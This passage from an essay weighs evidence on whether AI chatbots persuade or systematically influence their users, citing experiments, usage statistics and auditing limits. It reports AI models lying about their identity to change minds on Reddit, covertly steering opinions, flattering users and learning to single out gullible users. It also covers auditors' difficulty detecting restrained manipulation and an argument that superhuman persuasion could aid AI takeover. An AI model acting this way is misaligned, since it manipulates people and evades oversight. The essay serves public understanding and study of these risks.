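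Foreign influence operations seem to have had the same trouble finding an audience. OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT covered five. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and many had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But the report dates from 2024, before the models that beat the debaters, and OpenAI can only report the operations it catches. It might miss a campaign that passed for ordinary opinion.

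Simon also thinks that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once you have it. But he cites an estimate that chatbots could persuade a voter for $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If the estimate is right, the difficulty of getting attention makes AI's advantage modest but doesn't remove it.

Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments, and guesses that AI is overall more persuasive than a typical person but less persuasive than a typical professional. But Linch also describes a field test that points the other way, in which researchers in Zurich secretly had GPT-4o write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Its accounts ranked around the 98th percentile of users at changing minds. They also lied freely,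 posing at different times as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. The researchers scrapped the study after a backlash.

The Reddit result shows that chatbots can also persuade strangers who aren't paid to take part, though some of the effect may have come from the invented identities. The result also fits Tadepalli's and Simon's point about attention, because people go to that forum to read arguments against their views.

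Whether the argument reached people at all explains only part of the gap, however. In Velez's experiment, one overt conversation had more than ten times the effect of being in the covert group. The covert chatbot made its case to only about half the group, which accounts for a factor of about 2. Judging by the people who heard the argument recently, the delay before the survey may account for roughly another factor of 2. That leaves a factor of about 2.6 even among those people.

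The most likely reason for the rest is that the covert chatbot said so little about basic income. Its sentences on the topic totalled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the overt one. A company could reach more people, more often, by having its chatbot raise a topic constantly. But to match the overt conversation's effect, it would probably also have to draw users into a proper discussion, which is hard to do without their noticing.

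The exception is when users raise the topic themselves. Williams-Ceci's participants were already writing about standardised testing, so the assistant didn't have to change the subject. It shifted their views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, about as much as the overt conversation shifted views on basic income. Most of those who used such an assistant thought it was reasonable and balanced.

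## Are hundreds of millions of users being systematically influenced?

Critics of AI companies often point to how many people use their products. The blogger varunprajan writes that "Experiments at Meta and OpenAI affect hundreds of millions of users", so even small effects can change the lives of tens or hundreds of thousands of people. Velez and colleagues describe a related fear, that companies could change a chatbot's instructions or training to "steer what millions of users believe".

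Talk of "systematic influence" usually combines three claims:

1. Chatbots influence a very large number of people in some way.
2. They move those people in a common direction.
3. Someone intends this.

A chatbot that agreed with everybody would influence many people but push them in different directions. One that mistakenly gave every user the same wrong election date would push them all the same way. A company that secretly told its chatbot to favour a candidate would meet the third condition, but might not meet the other two if the attempt failed.

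Chatbots certainly have hundreds of millions of users. In November 2026, OpenAI's head of consumer products, Adam Fry, said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Google's Gemini app has reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026), and Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) specifies that this is a monthly count. We can't add the two figures, because many people use both. OpenAI's count can also include the same person more than once if they have several accounts or devices, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. But even if a third of the 1.2 billion were duplicates, 800 million people would remain.

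Chatbots influence most of their users in the weak sense that a useful answer changes what someone does next. They also increasingly influence where a conversation goes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) used the full ChatGPT histories of 300 regular users, about 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. ChatGPT suggested a next step in 43% of exchanges, and users followed 43% of those suggestions. The share of conversations in which someone followed at least one suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50%. However, accepting an offer to turn a list into a table would count as following a suggestion, so the increase doesn't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's beliefs.

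### What does a small effect mean among a billion people?

The average effect of a chatbot on all its users depends on two things:

average effect = share of users reached × average effect on those reached

For the covert chatbot in the basic income experiment, this is 0.51 × 0.068 ≈ 0.035 SD. This matches the measured average, apart from rounding, because the researchers calculated 0.068 from that average. The formula is more useful for comparing strategies. One open conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, so a company that got one user in ten to have such a conversation would move the average about as much as the covert chatbot did (0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036).

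The covert chatbot's estimated effect on a vote was 1 percentage point, which would be 10 million people among a billion users. But the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, or from 16 million people moving away from the chatbot's side to 37 million moving towards it. The estimate is this imprecise partly because turning answers on a five-point scale into a yes or no discards information, such as a shift from "strongly oppose" to "oppose".

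The interval includes zero, but an effect of 3 points would also fit the data. We also can't extrapolate the result to a billion users, because the participants were American voters whom the researchers paid to chat.

But small effects on huge numbers of people can be real. varunprajan cites a Facebook experiment in which a single message on the day of the 2010 US midterm elections got an extra 340,000 people to vote. The effect was a few tenths of a percent, but Facebook could detect it because it had so many users. To measure an effect on a yes-or-no choice to within 0.1 percentage points, an experimenter needs about 1.9 million people in each group. OpenAI could run such an experiment on its own users, but academics could hardly recruit that many people.

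### How often do people discuss politics with chatbots?

How many people a chatbot could reach with a political message depends on how often users bring up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) examined 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September 2026. Of these, 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. In about 0.01%, or around 25 conversations, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for.

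Part of the 5.75% comes from a broad definition. Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* analysed data from April and May using a narrower category, "politics and public record", and found that it made up about half a percent of US conversations, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of these conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

These are shares of conversations rather than of people. If someone had 40 conversations in a month, and each had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, the chance that at least one was about elections would be about 18%. The real share of users who discuss elections in a month is probably lower, because some people discuss them a lot and others never do. Velez and colleagues add that people who raise politics are probably the most politically engaged, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

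These shares rise around elections. On Election Day, about 10% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). Most people wanted information, but they were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding how to vote in contests with little publicity, such as judicial races and ballot measures. People know least about these contests, and persuasion experiments have found some of their largest effects on unfamiliar issues, so if chatbots ever swing an election, it seems more likely to be one for county judge than for president.

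Even a small share of conversations can matter. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to point out that political content made up only about 6% of what users saw, but this did little to reassure people who thought Facebook was affecting elections. The comparison is limited, though, because Facebook decided which political posts to show people, whereas chatbot users mostly bring up politics themselves.

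All the Claude figures come from one company's users, and only about 4% of US adults used Claude in a given week in spring 2026, according to a survey by Epoch AI and Ipsos. People who use ChatGPT or Gemini may talk about politics more or less often.

### Conversations that could leave people worse off

Chatbots might also affect people in ways unrelated to politics, and some of these are probably more harmful. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations described earlier, found severe potential to distort the user's beliefs in about one in 1,300. It also looked for two other patterns that could reduce people's autonomy, in which users handed the chatbot their moral judgements or their personal decisions. In the second pattern, for example, users asked Claude to write message after message to a romantic partner and sent them almost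 unchanged.

Severe cases of each pattern appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Milder cases were more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, where about 8% had at least moderate potential for one of the three patterns. The figure was below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048% of conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, the user had done something they appeared to regret, such as sending a message Claude had written and later saying "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues consider these figures a lower bound, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

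The figures could also be too high because another copy of Claude rated the conversations, and rare events are hard to count accurately. If it wrongly marked just one harmless conversation in 2,000 as a severe distortion of beliefs, those errors alone would produce a rate of 0.05%, about two-thirds of the 0.076% the study found. When the researchers compared Claude's ratings with people's, over 95% were within one level of each other on a four-level scale, but this doesn't show how many of the "severe" ratings were right.

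Anthropic has since warned researchers about a related problem with the system used in the study, which also summarises groups of similar conversations. Its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) says these summaries sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the system is instructed to favour clear descriptions of harm. This is a reason to be careful with the study's most vivid examples, but it matters less for the rates, because the scale behind them included "none".

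Sharma and colleagues calculate that even a small rate would give a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Most of these wouldn't push people in a common political direction, though. The chatbot confirms whatever each user brings to it, so one becomes surer that colleagues are spying on them, and another that they are a prophet.

### Why counting cases doesn't show what caused them

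In 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. varunprajan puts this at 560,000 people, which implies about 800 million users at the time.

We can't tell from this figure, or from the press reports of delusions, how many people are in trouble because of ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have made some of the 560,000 people worse, led others to get help, and made no difference to the rest. The same applies to OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs of suicidal planning or emotional reliance on ChatGPT.

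In conversations that users chose to rate, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for harm became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. This increase doesn't establish whether chatbots are systematically influencing users either. New Claude models came out in May, but different people may also have started rating conversations, or users may have begun to trust Claude with more personal matters.

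Companies already run randomised comparisons whenever they test a new version on some of their users. varunprajan calculates that if a new version changed the number of people with signs of psychosis or mania by 5%, it would affect tens of thousands of people (5% of 560,000 is 28,000). The 5% is an assumption, but the argument is sound, and it means OpenAI could answer much of this question from its own records. It could report whether the versions that users liked best also left more of them showing signs of a crisis.

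### Do chatbots push everyone the same way?

Influence on many people can still leave the public's average opinion where it was. The basic income experiment is a good example, because its covert chatbot argued against each person's existing view. Opponents moved 0.057 SD towards a basic income and supporters moved 0.022 SD away from it. About two-thirds of participants must have started as supporters for these figures to produce the overall average of 0.034, so the change in average opinion was roughly

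0.34 × 0.057 − 0.66 × 0.022 ≈ 0.005 SD

The chatbot changed individual people's views slightly and barely changed the average view. A company that wanted to pass a basic income law would have to argue for it with everyone, most of whom would already agree.

A flattering chatbot would instead make each side surer of itself. Average opinion might again stay the same while people grew further apart, which could be worse for a democracy than a small shift in one direction. Experimental results are mixed on whether this happens. The ordinary chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

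A chatbot that leans politically could shift the average opinion of its users, and companies have begun to test for political bias. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Anthropic described its efforts to train Claude for "political even-handedness", which means treating competing views with equal depth. At the time, the Trump administration was campaigning against what it called "woke AI", so what counts as neutral is itself politically disputed. By April 2026, Anthropic was measuring political bias as part of its preparation for elections, according to its *An update on our election safeguards* (2026).

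Such tests measure what the chatbot writes, not how it affects readers. A chatbot could describe both sides of a tax proposal equally well and still shift users' opinions in the same direction, if most of them had heard only one side before. Few people would object to that kind of influence.

The clearest evidence that a political lean affects readers is still the experiment by Shu and colleagues, in which GPT-4o's ordinary summaries of two historical events left people 0.14 SD more liberal than Wikipedia's accounts did. If one user in five had just read such a summary, the average shift among all users would be 0.028 SD, nearly as large as the covert chatbot's effect, although nobody had asked GPT-4o to persuade anyone. This is probably an overestimate for better-known subjects.

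Competing chatbots might also lean in different directions. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) traced which sources five AI models used when people asked about the 2026 Senate races. Grok often used the New York Times, while Claude relied on Wikipedia. Using different sources makes all five less likely to share the same errors, though it doesn't guarantee that their answers will differ.

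Outside politics, it's easier to find chatbots pushing people in the same direction. Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve", became more common in people's speech after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts written with ChatGPT's help, and a change in vocabulary is fairly harmless. But nobody at OpenAI set out to make people say "delve", so it is a plausible case of a chatbot influencing many people in the same way without anyone intending it. The agent in Anthropic's farming study is a more important case, because it nearly always made the same choices even when it had no instructions to favour anything.

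Voting advice could work in the same way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican Spencer Pratt from becoming mayor but was torn between two other candidates. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. She had asked for help, and the advice served her aim. But if thousands of people with the same aim asked the same question, most of them might get the same answer. One model's view of tactical voting would then have more influence than any newspaper columnist's.

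### Does anyone intend it, and would outsiders notice?

Grok's remarks about "white genocide" in May 2025 are the best-known case of a chatbot pushing a political message on users who hadn't asked for it. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt. If that is true, somebody intended the change, but the company as a whole may not have.

The episode shows how easily one edit can alter what a chatbot tells all its users. Nobody seems to have measured whether the message persuaded anyone, but Grok's answers were so clumsy that users noticed the change without help from auditors.

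OpenAI's flattering update of April 2025 comes closer to the claim about hundreds of millions of people, because it changed the manner of ChatGPT's default model. Across users, the model shifted towards approving of whatever they said, and the company seems to have wanted a chatbot that people liked rather than to promote any particular belief. Neither case involves a company secretly working to change its users' politics. No such case has come to light, though a successful one might go undetected.

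Outsiders have a reasonable chance of catching a crude attempt at covert persuasion. Velez and colleagues point out that it has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can send the same questions every week and look for changes. Several projects, including MIT's LLM Election Observatory, examined chatbots' answers about the midterms, according to Miyazaki and Thompson. A company that wanted to move its users to the left or right in general would be easier to catch than one pushing a single policy, because it would have to change answers on many topics.

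A restrained attempt is harder to spot. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment raised the subject in about 3.4% of conversations. An auditor imitating ordinary users would need about 87 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to show that it came up unusually often. If the company targeted only 2% of users, the auditor would need about 4,400 conversations for the same chance, spread over accounts that looked like different kinds of people. Such targeting is possible in principle, since a chatbot in the training experiments by Williams and colleagues learned to treat a gullible 2% of simulated users differently from the rest.

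Auditors also need something to compare the answers with. If someone suddenly edits a system prompt, auditors can compare answers from before and after the edit, but they can't do that for a bias that has been there since training. Even a clear change wouldn't show whether it was deliberate or a developer's mistake.

Studying real conversations would avoid the need for test accounts. In 2026, Anthropic let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, ask their own questions about samples of roughly 250,000 conversations each. Software answered the questions, and the researchers saw only totals and summaries. They could use this method to measure how often Claude raises a political subject before the user does. The weakness is that Anthropic runs the software, checks the results and removed or edited 2% to 3% of the summaries before sharing them. The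 method also requires the company's permission, which a company secretly manipulating its users would be least likely to give.

### Would better models change the answer?

The evidence so far comes from models that will soon be out of date. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could soon become much more persuasive than the best humans, without anything like hypnosis. Linch has in mind an AI that is substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than Zhou Enlai. It could spend months building a relationship with someone, or work on many people at once. It could also change what people think others will do, for example by convincing each general that all the others support a coup.

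Linch thinks such an AI could help AI systems take over. Even without a takeover, it could lead people to believe false things at a time when they need good judgement, or fix their preferences before they have thought them through.

Linch concedes that AI persuasion has mostly not affected the real world so far. People in industries that depend on persuasion use AI about as much as other office workers do. If AI were already as persuasive as the laboratory results suggest, we might expect them to have adopted it as eagerly as software engineers have. Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI can do AI research by itself.

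Sceptics can use the formula to reply that a better arguer has a larger effect on the people it reaches but doesn't make people ask about politics. To match the average effect of giving everyone one open conversation (0.36 SD), a covert chatbot that reached 51% of users would have to move each of them by 0.71 SD (0.36 ÷ 0.51). That is about twice the effect of the open conversation and more than ten times the effect of the covert remarks.

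A chatbot that argues harder also risks losing users, who can switch to another if they find it preachy. When Velez and colleagues gave a chatbot the instructions for open persuasion and had it answer users' ordinary messages, software that predicts what people like rated its replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than replies that persuaded covertly.

This is a good answer to the concern that a company could use a chatbot like today's to change political opinions within a few months. It is weaker for an AI that can make people want to discuss politics with it, because both parts of the formula would then grow. Velez and colleagues expect opportunities for persuasion to increase as people use chatbots for more of their lives, and note that even an effect as small as theirs could matter in a close election.

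The sceptics' answer also depends on the user happening to raise the subject. When someone gives an AI agent a job, such as choosing a pension or shortlisting candidates for a post, the subject is already part of the job. The agent only has to make a choice that the user doesn't overrule, and it can do that without changing the user's mind. The analysts in the farming study usually let the agent's choices stand, even though they were trained to question such decisions.
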